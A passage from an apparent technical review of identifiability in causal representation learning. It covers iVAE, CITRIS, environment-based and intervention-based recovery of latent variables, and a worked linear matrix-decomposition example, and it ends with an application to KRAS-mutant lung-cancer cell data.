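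The same team applied the idea to videos of ants, which biologists were using to study how a chemical affects grooming. Penalising a classifier when its errors varied from video to video cut the relative bias in the estimated effect from 100% to 20% in one of the two test designs. Nobody knows the true latent variables behind those videos, so the result is evidence that the method is useful, but not that it recovers those variables.

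The worked example suggests that constancy alone is not enough to identify z₂. When z₂ is the target, z₁ keeps its value, and when z₁ is the target, e₂ keeps its value, so constancy lets us identify z₁ and e₂. To identify z₂, we also need to know that the intervention on z₂ cut its link to z₁. We can express this as a statistical independence, but our reason to believe it comes from knowing how the intervention works.

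Causal assumptions matter most for recovering the causal graph. Yao and colleagues conclude that this generally requires either interventions or a restriction on the mechanisms, such as noise that is added to the effect of the causes. Imperfect interventions usually reveal only which variables are ancestors of which. For example, they could show that stress affects protein production, but not whether it does so directly or only by suppressing cell division.

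## Using labels, environment indices and time

Pairs of observations that share all their noise are rare, but most datasets record something about the conditions of each measurement, such as the drug a cell received or the hour of a recording. This information can serve as an auxiliary variable u if the distribution of the latent variables changes with u while the mixing function stays the same.

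### Two environments and a rotation

Take again the two independent Gaussians z₁ and z₂ whose variances are 1 and 1 in one environment, and 4 and 1 in another. The mixing is now a rotation by 45 degrees:

x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

In the first environment, x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and covariance 0, so the variance is the same in every direction. In the second, they have variance 2.5 and covariance 1.5. The eigenvectors of the second covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4, and (−1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. Projecting the measurements onto them gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = z₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 = z₂, which are the true variables. It is enough that z₁ and z₂ are independent in both environments, so the analyst does not need to know that only one variance changed.

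The comparison works for more than rotations. With any invertible linear mixing x = Gz, the two covariance matrices are Σ₁ = GD₁Gᵀ and Σ₂ = GD₂Gᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ hold the latent variances on their diagonals. Therefore

Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = G(D₂D₁⁻¹)G⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the ratios of each variable's two variances, and its eigenvectors are the columns of G. *Blind source separation for non-stationary random fields* (Muehlmann, Bachoc and Nordhausen, 2021) proves that two covariance matrices identify the mixing, up to order, sign and scale, if and only if no two of these ratios are equal.

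If both variances had risen from 1 to 4, the second covariance matrix would be four times the identity, and every direction would be an eigenvector. The same ambiguity arises with unequal variances if both change by the same factor. For example, if they go from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, the second covariance matrix is three times the first.

A shift in the mean does not help either. Suppose the variances stay at 1 and the mean of z₁ rises from 0 to 3. The measurements x₁ and x₂ are then independent Gaussians with variance 1 in both environments, and both means rise to 2.12. The data are therefore consistent with x₁ and x₂ themselves being the latent variables.

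Adding environments can separate variables whose variances change by the same factor in one environment. Suppose that, relative to a baseline, the variances of z₁ and z₂ quadruple in one environment and those of z₂ and z₃ quadruple in another. Neither comparison separates all three variables, but the two together do. *Spatial Blind Source Separation* (2018) requires every pair of variables to differ in at least one of the matrices after rescaling by the baseline.

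### The theorem for nonlinear mixing

When the mixing is nonlinear, covariances are no longer enough, but ratios of densities take over their role. The density of x at a point is the density of z there, multiplied by a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space. That factor is the same in every environment, so it cancels when we compare two of them. In the example above,

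log p(x | second) − log p(x | first) = ⅜z₁² − log 2,

whatever the mixing function is. The left-hand side can be estimated from measurements alone, for instance by training a classifier to tell the environments apart. It therefore reveals z₁² up to constants. The square hides the sign, but a smooth coordinate can match it only by being z₁ or −z₁ throughout.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this idea into a theorem and a method, the identifiable VAE or iVAE. They assume x = f(z) + noise, with f injective, and a prior in which the latent variables are independent once u is known:

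p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

This is a conditional exponential family. Each variable has k sufficient statistics Tᵢⱼ, and u affects the density only through their weights λᵢⱼ(u). The base measure Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on u, the statistics are z and z², so k = 2.

With n latent variables, the theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values of u. Subtracting the weights at one of these values from the weights at each of the other nk gives an nk × nk matrix L. This matrix must be invertible, so the weights must change across environments in nk independent directions.

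| What changes with u (Gaussian latents) | Statistics per variable | Values of u for 5 variables | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 1 (z) | 6 | Affine |
| Variance only | 1 (z²) | 6 | Element-wise |
| Mean and variance | 2 (z and z²) | 11 | Element-wise |

Two or more statistics generally give element-wise recovery under mild smoothness conditions. A single statistic does so if it is not monotonic, meaning it both rises and falls, as z² does. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only that the true statistics are an invertible linear mixture of the learned ones, plus a constant.

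The proof compares two models that fit the data equally well in every environment:

1. **Remove the noise.** Under a mild condition on the noise, two distributions that match after the same noise is added to both must have matched before.
2. **Subtract the reference environment.** Taking logarithms and subtracting cancels the stretching factor and the base measure. This leaves LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b, where the tilde marks the second model and b is constant.
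3. **Invert L.** This gives T(z) = AT̃(z̃) + c, with A an invertible matrix.
4. **Show that A does not mix variables.** If only the variances change, step 3 makes z̃₁² equal to a·z₁² + b·z₂² + c for some constants. When there are two variables, each free to take any real value, z̃₁ is zero along a whole curve in the plane. The right-hand side can never be negative, so it can be zero along a curve only if a or b is zero, and z̃₁ depends on a single true variable. If only the means change, the squares disappear from the equation and any rotation satisfies it.

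The number of environments needed grows with the number of variables, as is typical. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) contrasts this with the case where the causal variables are observed. In that case, two environments besides the original one are enough to find the graph, so recovering the variables accounts for much of the need for more environments.

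In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 environments of 1,000 samples each, iVAE reached an MCC (the average correlation between matched true and learned variables) above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two of the modified VAEs from the 2018 experiment failed. Khemakhem and colleagues drew the weights at random for each environment, which makes L invertible almost surely. In real environments, L is not guaranteed to be invertible. The theorem also covers only continuous measurements, so it does not apply when iVAE is used directly on gene counts. The published paper had claimed that the theorem covered discrete measurements too, but the team later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

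### When the latent variables cause one another

The main drawback of iVAE is that it requires the latent variables to be independent given u. If u is the drug each cell received and stress suppresses cell division, stress and division are still correlated among cells that received the same drug, which violates this requirement.

If the environments change only the distributions of the noise terms and leave the causal equations alone, iVAE can still recover the noise terms instead of the causal variables, much as a model of independent factors did with paired data. The theorem applies to the noise terms because they are independent given u and one fixed function, which combines the causal equations with the mixing function, maps them to the measurements. If the equations change too, no fixed function maps the noise terms to the measurements, and the argument fails.

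*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) drops the independence condition and shows how to recover the Markov network of the latent variables, an undirected graph that links two variables if they remain dependent when all the others are held fixed. Two variables are unlinked exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log density, ∂² log p/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ, is zero everywhere. If these derivatives vary enough across environments, choosing the model with the fewest links recovers the network. Each learned variable may still mix a true variable with some of that variable's "intimate neighbours", which are neighbours linked to all of its other neighbours. In the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, the learned version of z₂ is not mixed with z₁ or z₃ because those two are not linked to each other, but the learned versions of z₁ and z₃ may each be mixed with z₂.

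A Markov network has no arrows, so Ng, Xie and colleagues add third derivatives to find them in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025, revised April 2026). They study what they call general environments, in which interventions may be soft and may change several variables at once, and the analyst does not know which variables they change or which environments share a target. Earlier results for such environments needed linear mixing or recovered only an undirected graph. The new theorem allows any smooth invertible mixing function, but requires each latent variable to equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A second version lets the size of the noise depend on the causes.

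Third derivatives show direction because of how a variable with no effects enters the density. Suppose z₂ = z₁² + noise, with all noise of variance 1. Then

log p(z) = −½z₁² − ½(z₂ − z₁²)² + constant.

The second derivative with respect to z₂ is −1 everywhere, so any further derivative is zero. The second derivative with respect to z₁ is −1 − 6z₁² + 2z₂, which varies from point to point because z₁ also appears in the equation for its effect. The variable with the constant second derivative is therefore last in the causal chain. The method finds such a variable, identifies its causes from the Markov network, fixes that part of the graph, and repeats the search among the remaining variables.

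The mechanisms must change in enough different ways for the argument to work. At every value of the latent variables, we collect the first, second and third derivatives of the log density that the graph does not force to zero. Relative to a reference environment, the changes in this list must point in as many independent directions as the list has entries. The same must hold for every subset of variables that includes all its own ancestors. The minimum number of environments is

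3n + 3·(links) + (triangles) − 2·(variables without effects) + 1,

where links and triangles refer to the Markov network. A chain of three variables needs 14 environments and a chain of ten needs 56, whereas the Markov network of the three-variable chain needs only nine. The condition also rules out causal equations that are linear in every environment, since all their third derivatives are zero. This excludes the linear chain of stress, division and protein-making programs, however many environments there are.

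If the conditions hold, the method recovers the whole graph, and each variable up to mixing with its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of the variable that also directly cause all of its effects. In the three-variable chain, the method recovers z₁ and z₂ without mixing, but z₃ may be mixed with z₂ because it has no effects that could distinguish the two. As with soft interventions in paired data, more environments cannot separate them if none of those environments removes the arrow from z₂ to z₃.

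In small experiments, Ng and colleagues simulated three latent variables under two graphs, a chain and one with two causes of a common effect. They trained a VAE whose prior contains a learnable graph and report that it found the correct structure both times. Scatter plots show a clear one-to-one match for the first two variables and a looser one for the third, as the theorem predicts, but they give no numerical score or comparison with another method. The simulated mechanisms are piecewise linear, so their third derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the theorem does not strictly cover them.

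### Using the order of events

If causes act only from one moment to the next, the latent variables at one moment are conditionally independent given the previous moment, even though they influence one another over time. In video, the previous frame can then serve as part of the auxiliary variable.

Past observations alone may not be enough to identify the variables. For example, suppose a ball moves in two dimensions, and its last position shifts the mean of its next one, but the noise is Gaussian with equal, constant variances. This is the mean-only case again, and any pair of perpendicular axes describes the motion equally well. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) adds a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step. It does not require the values that the interventions set, and the interventions may be soft. Its model lets each group of learned coordinates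 depend on the previous state and on the intervention label of only one variable. A blend of horizontal and vertical position would depend on both labels, so it cannot fit this model.

The method cannot separate two variables if interventions always target both together or never target either. Lippe and colleagues prove that in some such systems, no method can tell the two variables apart. Even with suitable labels, the method recovers only the part of a variable that the intervention affects. For example, if an intervention moves a ball from one box to another but keeps its position relative to the box, the model assigns the choice of box to the variable and puts the relative position into a leftover group.

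CITRIS was tested on rendered videos of a teapot, with interventions on each variable in about 10% of frames. The learned groups predicted their own variables with an average R² of 0.96, or 0.98 for a version built on a pretrained autoencoder. An adapted iVAE given the same labels and previous frames reached 0.78 at best, so the gain came from tying each group to one label. These videos were built to meet CITRIS's assumptions, but *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS failed on both a simple physical system and a synthetic imitation of it.

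CITRIS also assumes that no causal variable affects another within a single time step. If a camera takes one frame per second and a switch turns on a lamp in a millisecond, the cause and effect appear in the same frame. The extension iCITRIS allows such instantaneous links, but the analyst must still know the intervention targets, and the interventions must cut their targets off from any instantaneous causes.

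In *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*, Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara (2026) assume that each latent variable depends on others at the same moment, on past values, and on its own noise. The causal equations stay fixed while the noise distributions change with an observed variable u, such as the season. The authors prove that the latent variables can be recovered element-wise, along with both the instantaneous and the lagged arrows, without intervention labels or cut links.

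The proof begins with second derivatives and a Markov network, which leave intimate neighbours mixed, and then uses links across time to separate them. Suppose stress suppresses division within a single step and each program also persists from one step to the next. Once the other variables are held fixed, stress at the previous step is linked to current stress but not to current division, and division at the next step is linked to current division but not to current stress. A learned variable that blended the two programs would have extra links, but under the theorem, the learned model can have no more links than the true one. To find the causal arrows, the method learns to compute each variable's noise from the present and past states. The states needed, apart from the variable's own present value, are its direct causes.

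Differences in past states count as variation, as do differences between environments, but the noise distributions must still satisfy a full-rank condition much like iVAE's. The guarantee does not cover linear dynamics with instantaneous links. In simulations with five latent variables and 256 environments, the method reached an MCC of 0.951, against 0.764 for the best competitor. iVAE scored only 0.230, below a β-VAE that ignored u (0.482), so an auxiliary variable can help very little when the independence assumption is wrong. On real data, Yamada and colleagues could test only forecasting. Their representation gave the lowest error for human walking and in five of eight weather regions, but the β-VAE beat it in two of the other three. Since the β-VAE is not guaranteed to recover any of the true variables, good forecasts are weak evidence that a representation has the right ones.

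### Signs that the environments vary too little

With linear mixing, the variance ratios are the eigenvalues of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹, so a user can inspect them directly. If 1,000 Gaussian samples from each environment give ratios of 4.0, 1.1 and 1.0, each with a sampling error of about 6%, the first axis is well determined, but the other two could be almost any pair of directions in their plane. When the user recomputes the axes on random resamples of the data, those two will change direction from one resample to the next.

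With many environments, the usual method is to find the axes that make all the covariance matrices as nearly diagonal as possible. Bachoc, Muehlmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals*, prove that this method converges to the correct axes as the number of environments grows, even if each environment stays small. In their setting, where every latent variable has the same average variance, the variances must differ from one another by some fixed margin in a share of the environments that does not shrink toward zero as more are added. Adding environments that barely differ does not meet this condition.

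For iVAE, the corresponding check uses the weights λ(u) that the trained prior assigns to each environment. It subtracts the reference environment's weights from the others and computes the singular values of the resulting matrix. If the true L is invertible and the model fits perfectly, the learned matrix is also invertible, so a singular value near zero suggests that L is not invertible or that the model fits poorly. Estimation error will keep that value from being exactly zero. A sensible baseline is the singular values obtained after shuffling the environment labels and retraining.

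This check can reveal that a dataset has many environments but too little variety among them. Fifty doses of one drug are 50 environments, but if every weight changes in proportion to the dose, all the differences lie along one line and L has rank one. The rank can be higher if the variables respond to the dose along different curves. In an example from Khemakhem and colleagues, two variances equal u and u², and any three distinct positive values of u are enough.

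A classifier that cannot tell the environments apart is also a bad sign, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that a method has recovered the latent variables. In one simulation by Khemakhem and colleagues, the average of a single measurement was enough to identify the environment. An older method that learns by classifying environments therefore reached high accuracy without recovering the latent variables.

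## Linear mixing: recovering the variables by matrix decomposition

With linear mixing, two covariance matrices can identify latent variables that are independent in both environments. If the variables cause one another, the same calculation still returns an answer, because for any two covariance matrices, some choice of axes makes both diagonal. That answer is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the two matrices. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) proves that one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover both the variables and their graph. The proof gives an algorithm that uses only covariance matrices and standard linear algebra.

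### The model in matrix form

The causal equations are linear. In environment k,

z = Aₖz + Sₖε,

where Aₖ holds the causal coefficients, Sₖ is a diagonal matrix of noise standard deviations, and the noise terms in ε are uncorrelated with variance 1. Squires and colleagues number the variables so that every cause has a higher number than its effects, which puts all the nonzero coefficients above the diagonal of Aₖ. Collecting the z terms gives

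Bₖz = ε, with Bₖ = Sₖ⁻¹(I − Aₖ),

or z = Bₖ⁻¹ε. Row i of Bₖ holds the whole mechanism of zᵢ. Multiplying it by z subtracts the causes' contribution from zᵢ and divides by the noise's standard deviation, which leaves εᵢ.

The measurements are x = Gz, where z is the vector of latent variables and G is the same in every environment. There is no measurement noise. G must have full column rank, which requires at least as many measurements as latent variables. Let H be the pseudoinverse of G, so that z = Hx. Row i of H, written hᵢ, contains the weights that compute zᵢ from the measurements, so finding H recovers the variables.

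Since the covariance of z is (BₖᵀBₖ)⁻¹, the precision matrix of x is

Θₖ = HᵀBₖᵀBₖH.

If there are more measurements than latent variables, the covariance of x has no ordinary inverse, and Θₖ is its pseudoinverse, which has rank d, the number of latent variables. The data determine each Θₖ, and the task is to factor these matrices. A single Θₖ can be factored in infinitely many ways, but all the environments share one H, and a single-node intervention changes only one row of B.

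For a small example, let z₂ be a stress program that suppresses a division program z₁, with z₂ = ε₂ and z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, take

H = (0.5, 1; 1, 1) and B₀ = (1, 1; 0, 1).

Environment 1 removes the effect of z₂ on z₁ and leaves z₁ with variance 1. Environment 2 lowers the variance of z₂ from 1 to 1/4, which counts as a perfect intervention because z₂ has no causes whose effects must be removed.

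| Environment | Bₖ | Θₖ | Θₖ − Θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: untreated | (1, 1; 0, 1) | (3.25, 4; 4, 5) | – |
| 1: z₁ cut off from z₂ | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1.25, 1.5; 1.5, 2) | (−2, −2.5; −2.5, −3) |
| 2: variance of z₂ lowered | (1, 1; 0, 2) | (6.25, 7; 7, 8) | (3, 3; 3, 3) |

The analyst has only the precision matrices and the differences between them, and does not know which environment targets which variable.

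### What one intervention does to the precision matrix

The product BᵀB is a sum with one term for each row of B, namely the outer product of that row with itself. A single-node intervention changes only the target's row, so when we subtract Θ₀ from Θₖ, every other term cancels:

Θₖ − Θ₀ = uuᵀ − vvᵀ.

Here u is Hᵀ times the target's new row, written as a column, and v is Hᵀ times its old row.

If the target has no causes, each of these rows has a single nonzero entry, in the target's own position. Both u and v are then multiples of hᵢ, so the difference is a multiple of hᵢhᵢᵀ and has rank 1.

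If the target has causes, the old row includes them and the new row after a perfect intervention does not, so u and v are not parallel. Applying the difference to any vector w gives (u·w)u − (v·w)v. This is zero only if w is perpendicular to both u and v, so the difference has rank 2.

In the example, the difference for environment 2 is 3 times the all-ones matrix, which is the outer product of (1, 1) with itself. This difference has rank 1, so environment 2's target has no causes, and the target's row of H is proportional to (1, 1). The difference for environment 1 has determinant 6 − 6.25 = −0.25, so its rank is 2 and environment 1's target has a cause. This difference equals the outer product of (0.5, 1) with itself minus that of (1.5, 2) with itself, but many other pairs of vectors give the same matrix, so the analyst cannot yet identify (0.5, 1).

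The rank test can mistake a variable that has causes for one that has none. This happens when an intervention changes only the variable's noise level and leaves its causal coefficients alone, because the whole row is then multiplied by a constant and the difference has rank 1. Squires and colleagues rule out such interventions by assumption, and give a two-variable example in which independent variables would fit every environment without this assumption. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, describe the rank pattern as a "rank-one fingerprint" on which many later methods rely, and note that it no longer holds when one intervention changes several variables.

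### A decomposition that follows the causal order

Once the analyst knows the direction of a variable without causes, they can simplify the other differences by removing that direction from them. The RQ decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, does this kind of removal row by row. It writes H = RQ, where R is upper triangular and the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. The computation scales the last row of H to length 1, removes the component along that direction from the row above, scales the remainder to length 1, and continues upwards.

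This procedure needs the rows in a single sequence, but a causal graph may not provide one. Two programs that do not affect each other, even indirectly, have no natural order. Squires and colleagues therefore define a *partial-order RQ decomposition*, in which ancestors, meaning direct and indirect causes, take the place of "rows further down":

- Each row qᵢ of Q has length 1 and is perpendicular to qⱼ for every ancestor j of i.
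- The entry Rᵢⱼ is zero unless j is i itself or one of its ancestors, and the diagonal entries of R are not negative.

Suppose two unrelated variables have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) in H. The partial-order decomposition only rescales these rows, to (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. The ordinary decomposition would replace (1, 0) with (1, −1)/√2, and listing the variables in the opposite order would change its result. For a given causal order, the partial-order decomposition is unique.

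In the running example, z₂ is an ancestor of z₁, so q₂ is (1, 1)/√2, and we get q₁ by removing that direction from h₁ = (0.5, 1). The part of h₁ along (1, 1) is (0.75, 0.75). Subtracting it leaves (−0.25, 0.25), which scales to the unit vector q₁ = (−1, 1)/√2. This calculation used H, which the analyst does not have, so the algorithm finds the same directions from the precision matrices.

### The algorithm

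The row space of Θₖ − Θ₀ (all linear combinations of its rows) lies within the span of hᵢ for the target and hⱼ for each of its direct causes. If the algorithm has found all the direct causes and removes their directions, only one direction is left, whereas two are left if it has missed a direct cause.

1. **Start at the top of the graph.** Find an environment whose difference from Θ₀ has rank 1. Its row space is a single direction, which becomes a row of Q.
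2. **Work downwards.** Project the remaining differences so that they are perpendicular to every direction found so far. Pick an environment for which one dimension is left. The algorithm has already found all the direct causes of its target.
3. **Find the ancestors.** For each variable found earlier, repeat the projection without removing that variable's direction. If one dimension is still left, the variable was not needed, so drop it from the list. The variables that stay on the list include all the direct causes and only ancestors. Record them, and their own ancestors, as ancestors of the new target. Then remove only the directions on the list, and take the direction that is left as the target's row of Q.
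4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until every environment has its row.
5. **Take Cholesky factors.** For each environment, including the untreated one, compute (Q⁺)ᵀΘₖQ⁺, where Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q. Write the result as CₖᵀCₖ, with Cₖ upper triangular and positive on the diagonal. Only one such Cₖ exists.
6. **Read off R.** Cₖ differs from C₀ in exactly one row, which identifies the target. Copy that row of Cₖ into R.
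7. **Rebuild H and B.** Multiply R by Q and rescale each row so that its largest entry is 1. This gives H. A Cholesky factor of (H⁺)ᵀΘ₀H⁺ then gives B₀, and replacing the target's row gives each Bₖ.

Steps 5 and 6 work because Θₖ = QᵀRᵀBₖᵀBₖRQ, so the Cholesky factor is BₖR up to signs and labels. A perfect intervention leaves the target's row of Bₖ with a single nonzero entry, λ, which is 1 divided by the target's standard deviation in that environment. The target's row of BₖR is therefore λ times its row of R. After a soft intervention, it would instead mix the target's row of R with the rows of its causes, although steps 1 to 4 would still find the causal order.

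Now we can finish the example. Environment 2 has the rank-1 difference, so the direction for its target is (1, 1)/√2. Removing that from the row space of environment 1's difference leaves (1, −1)/√2. Without the removal there are two dimensions, so the target of environment 2 is an ancestor of the target of environment 1. The algorithm makes the first entry of each direction positive, so it has −q₁ instead of q₁, but the sign will drop out. After multiplying by √2 to clear the fractions, the Cholesky factors are:

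| Environment | √2 · Cₖ | Row that differs from C₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, −3.5; 0, 2) | – |
| 1 | (0.5, −1.5; 0, 2) | Row 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, −3.5; 0, 4) | Row 2 |

The rows of R are therefore (0.5, −1.5)/√2 and (0, 4)/√2. Multiplying by Q gives

½ · (0.5 · (1, −1) − 1.5 · (1, 1)) = (−0.5, −1)

and

½ · 4 · (1, 1) = (2, 2).

Rescaling turns these into (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), the true rows of H. We divided (2, 2) by 2, which is λ for environment 2, so z₂ has standard deviation 1/2 there and variance 1/4, the correct value.

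Inverting H gives G = (−2, 2; 2, −1), and GᵀΘ₀G = (1, 1; 1, 2). The Cholesky factor of this product is B₀ = (1, 1; 0, 1). Its off-diagonal entry of 1 means the causal coefficient is −1, so z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁ and the arrow goes from z₂ to z₁.

With more variables, the last step also separates direct causes from indirect ones. In a chain z₃ → z₂ → z₁, steps 1 to 4 would show that z₃ is an ancestor of z₁, but not whether it also has a direct arrow to z₁. The entry in row 1, column 3 of B₀ is zero, so there is no direct arrow.

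The theorem guarantees recovery up to relabelling and units, the strongest of the usual grades of identifiability. The convention about the largest entry fixes the units but has no physical meaning. The analyst does not need to know the intervention targets or the number of latent variables, which equals the rank of Θ₀. The analyst can also tell whether two interventions have the same target because, barring coincidences, the difference between the precision matrices of their environments has rank 1 if they do and higher rank if they don't.

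When nobody recorded which environment was untreated, Squires and colleagues identify it by summing the ranks of each environment's differences from all the others and choosing the smallest total. The totals can tie, as they do in the example, where they are 3 for the untreated environment, 3 for environment 2 and 4 for environment 1. The Cholesky factors break the tie, because C₁ and C₂ differ in both rows, so environment 2 cannot be the baseline for single-node interventions. Most experimenters know which cells they left untreated, so the tie matters little in practice.

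Because the method uses only covariances, it works with Gaussian noise, where higher moments contain no further information. Other methods can also exploit non-Gaussian noise. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove that when the mixing is linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough for causal equations of any form, not only linear ones. They compare scores, the gradients of the log density, instead of precision matrices.

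### Why a missing intervention can spoil the answer

Without interventions, a model with independent latent variables always fits the data. Replacing z with the noise terms ε = B₀z and G with GB₀⁻¹ leaves the measurements unchanged but removes every arrow from the graph.

Adding some interventions may not help. Suppose the analyst has the untreated environment and environment 2, but nobody has intervened on z₁. The covariance matrices of x are (20, −16; −16, 13) and (8, −7; −7, 6.25). Now take independent latent variables with variances 1 and 1 in the untreated environment, 1 and 1/4 in environment 2, and the mixing matrix

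Ĝ = (−2, 4; 2, −3).

In the untreated environment, the first measurement has variance 4 + 16 = 20, the second has variance 4 + 9 = 13, and their covariance is −4 − 12 = −16. In environment 2, the second latent variable's contributions shrink to a quarter, so the variances are 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, and the covariance is −4 − 3 = −7. All six values match, but a biologist who trusted this model would conclude that stress has no effect on division.

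In the alternative model, the second variable is still z₂, but the first is z₁ + z₂, which equals ε₁. This moves the effect of stress on division from the causal equations to the mixing matrix. In environment 1, z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1, so z₁ + z₂ has covariance 1 with z₂. To match this covariance, the alternative model would need an intervention that makes two independent variables dependent, which a perfect intervention cannot do.

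The same substitution works in larger graphs when a variable has causes but no effects and no experiment targets it. The variable's row of B is the same in every environment, so one fixed change to H can replace the variable with its own noise. No other causal equation contains the variable, so the other rows of B don't change. The new model fits every environment but lacks the arrows into that variable. To rule out this substitution for every possible graph, an experimenter needs d interventions and an untreated environment, or d + 1 datasets in all.

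This is a worst-case requirement. For any number of interventions below d, there are models and choices of target for which every method fails, though other choices may do better. If the analyst has the untreated environment and environment 1 but not environment 2, the difference has rank 2, so the target has a cause. With only two variables, that determines the graph from a single intervention. Squires and colleagues report preliminary computational evidence that the numbers in H and B remain undetermined in such cases, and the example agrees with this. The matrix H = (1, 2/3; 2/3, 1), with the equation z₁ = −2z₂ + noise, fits both environments exactly and gives the right graph, but both variables are wrong.

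When the causal variables are observed, identifying the graph takes d − 1 single-node interventions in the worst case. Recovering the variables as well takes only one more.

Getting enough interventions may be easier than making sure that each one is a perfect single-node intervention. Uhler and Zhang note that a genome-wide CRISPR screen can include thousands of perturbations. Squires and colleagues, however, do not expect every small molecule to affect just one cellular mechanism. They suggest keeping only the selective ones, but that leaves fewer interventions to cover all the latent variables. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2025) count access to single-node data among the stringent assumptions that are easy to violate in practice.

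### Ranks in finite samples

In real data, sampling error gives almost every difference full rank, so the algorithm needs a softer test. Squires and colleagues use the singular values of the projected difference, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure its size along successive perpendicular directions. Their score is

ρ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

which equals 1 for a matrix of rank 1. In each round, the algorithm picks the environment with the highest score and keeps the leading singular vector as the new row of Q. When it looks for ancestors, it treats any score of at least 0.99 as rank 1. A stricter cut-off such as 0.999 gives a graph with more arrows, and a looser one such as 0.8 gives fewer.

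The team tested this version on simulated data that met all the assumptions. At each sample size they generated 500 random models with five latent variables, ten measurements and about three quarters of the possible arrows. Each intervention removed all the arrows into its target and raised the target's noise variance from a value between 2 and 4 to one between 6 and 8, so the changes were large. As the sample size rose from 2,500 to 250,000, the median errors in H and B₀ fell, and the method found all five targets in a growing share of the models.

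Near-equal singular values are a sign that the method is failing. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring environment in each round even if none scores well, so a user should check that score. If the two largest singular values are 5.0 and 0.1, the score is 0.9996 and the direction is clear. If they are 5.0 and 4.8, the score is at most 0.52, and the chosen direction is as unstable as axes whose variance ratios are nearly equal. Near-equal values can occur because the sample is too small, an intervention changed more than one variable, or no intervention targeted one of the causes. The error carries over to later rounds, because the algorithm removes the wrong direction from everything that follows.

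A related check can be done before any projection. A single-node intervention gives a difference of rank at most 2, so the two largest singular values should account for nearly all of it. Squires and colleagues tried this check on 500 models with one target per intervention and 500 with two, and with 2,500 samples it distinguished the two groups much better than chance. Passing the check does not prove that each intervention had a single target, because intervening on two variables at once also gives a difference of rank 2 if the graph has no arrows.

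Very unequal singular values can also make the rank test fail. In the running example, the rank-2 difference has singular values of about 5.05 and 0.05, so its score is 0.9999. This is above the default cut-off of 0.99, so the test would treat the difference as rank 1 and leave z₂ out of the ancestors of z₁, even with unlimited data. With exact precision matrices, the Cholesky steps would still return the right H and coefficient, so the causal order would contradict B₀. A better test would compare the small singular value with its sampling error. With 2,500 Gaussian samples per environment, that error is about 0.002, so 0.05 is clearly not zero.

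In 2024, Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues gave the first guarantees on how many samples such methods need, for linear mixing with one intervention per variable, in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. They count the eigenvalues above a threshold instead of using exact ranks. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the error could take 16 times as many samples, though the true requirement may be lower. Lee and colleagues say that even basic statistical properties of these methods are still poorly understood, including for linear models.

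If each gene count has its own independent measurement error, the covariance of x has full rank and the formula for Θₖ no longer holds. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) focuses on estimation from noisy samples, and to do so assumes that the graph and the intervention targets are known.

### The lung-cancer cells

Squires and colleagues also applied the method to RNA measurements from 90,000 cells of a lung-cancer line. Ursu and colleagues had made these cells overexpress 83 different mutant forms of KRAS, a gene that often drives cancer. Cells with the normal form of the gene served as the untreated environment.

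The true latent variables in these cells are unknown, so the team first ran a semi-synthetic test. They fitted the model to ten high-impact mutations and 100 genes, set the smallest entries of the fitted B matrices to zero, and treated the result as the truth. They then generated new data from this model and ran the method on it. The method recovered the model, but the team used 1 million to 100 million samples because the fitted effects were smaller than those in the earlier simulations. Even 1 million samples is about 11 times the size of the original dataset. The test shows that the method can work at realistic effect sizes if the model is correct, but it gives no reason to trust the estimates from the 90,000 real cells.

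The team then ran the method on all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes from a set that helps regulate cell growth. Five mutations at positions 12 and 13 of the protein targeted latent variables with many connections and several descendants. Biologists already knew that mutations at these two positions cause cancer, so the result is plausible.

But the implementation sets the number of latent variables equal to the number of interventions and gives every intervention a different target. It therefore assumes that 83 mutations of one gene disrupt 83 separate mechanisms, even when mutations alter the same position in the protein. The data could not have contradicted the number 83, because a precision matrix for 83 genes has rank at most 83.

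The team also used the learned H to compute the same latent variables for 589 lung-cancer patients in a separate database. Five of the variables were associated with survival, at a threshold that allows about 10% false discoveries. This suggests the combinations of genes carry medical information, but a wrong mixture of the same growth genes might predict survival just as well. Squires and colleagues describe the output as exploratory and say the method needs further development before it can match complex real data.

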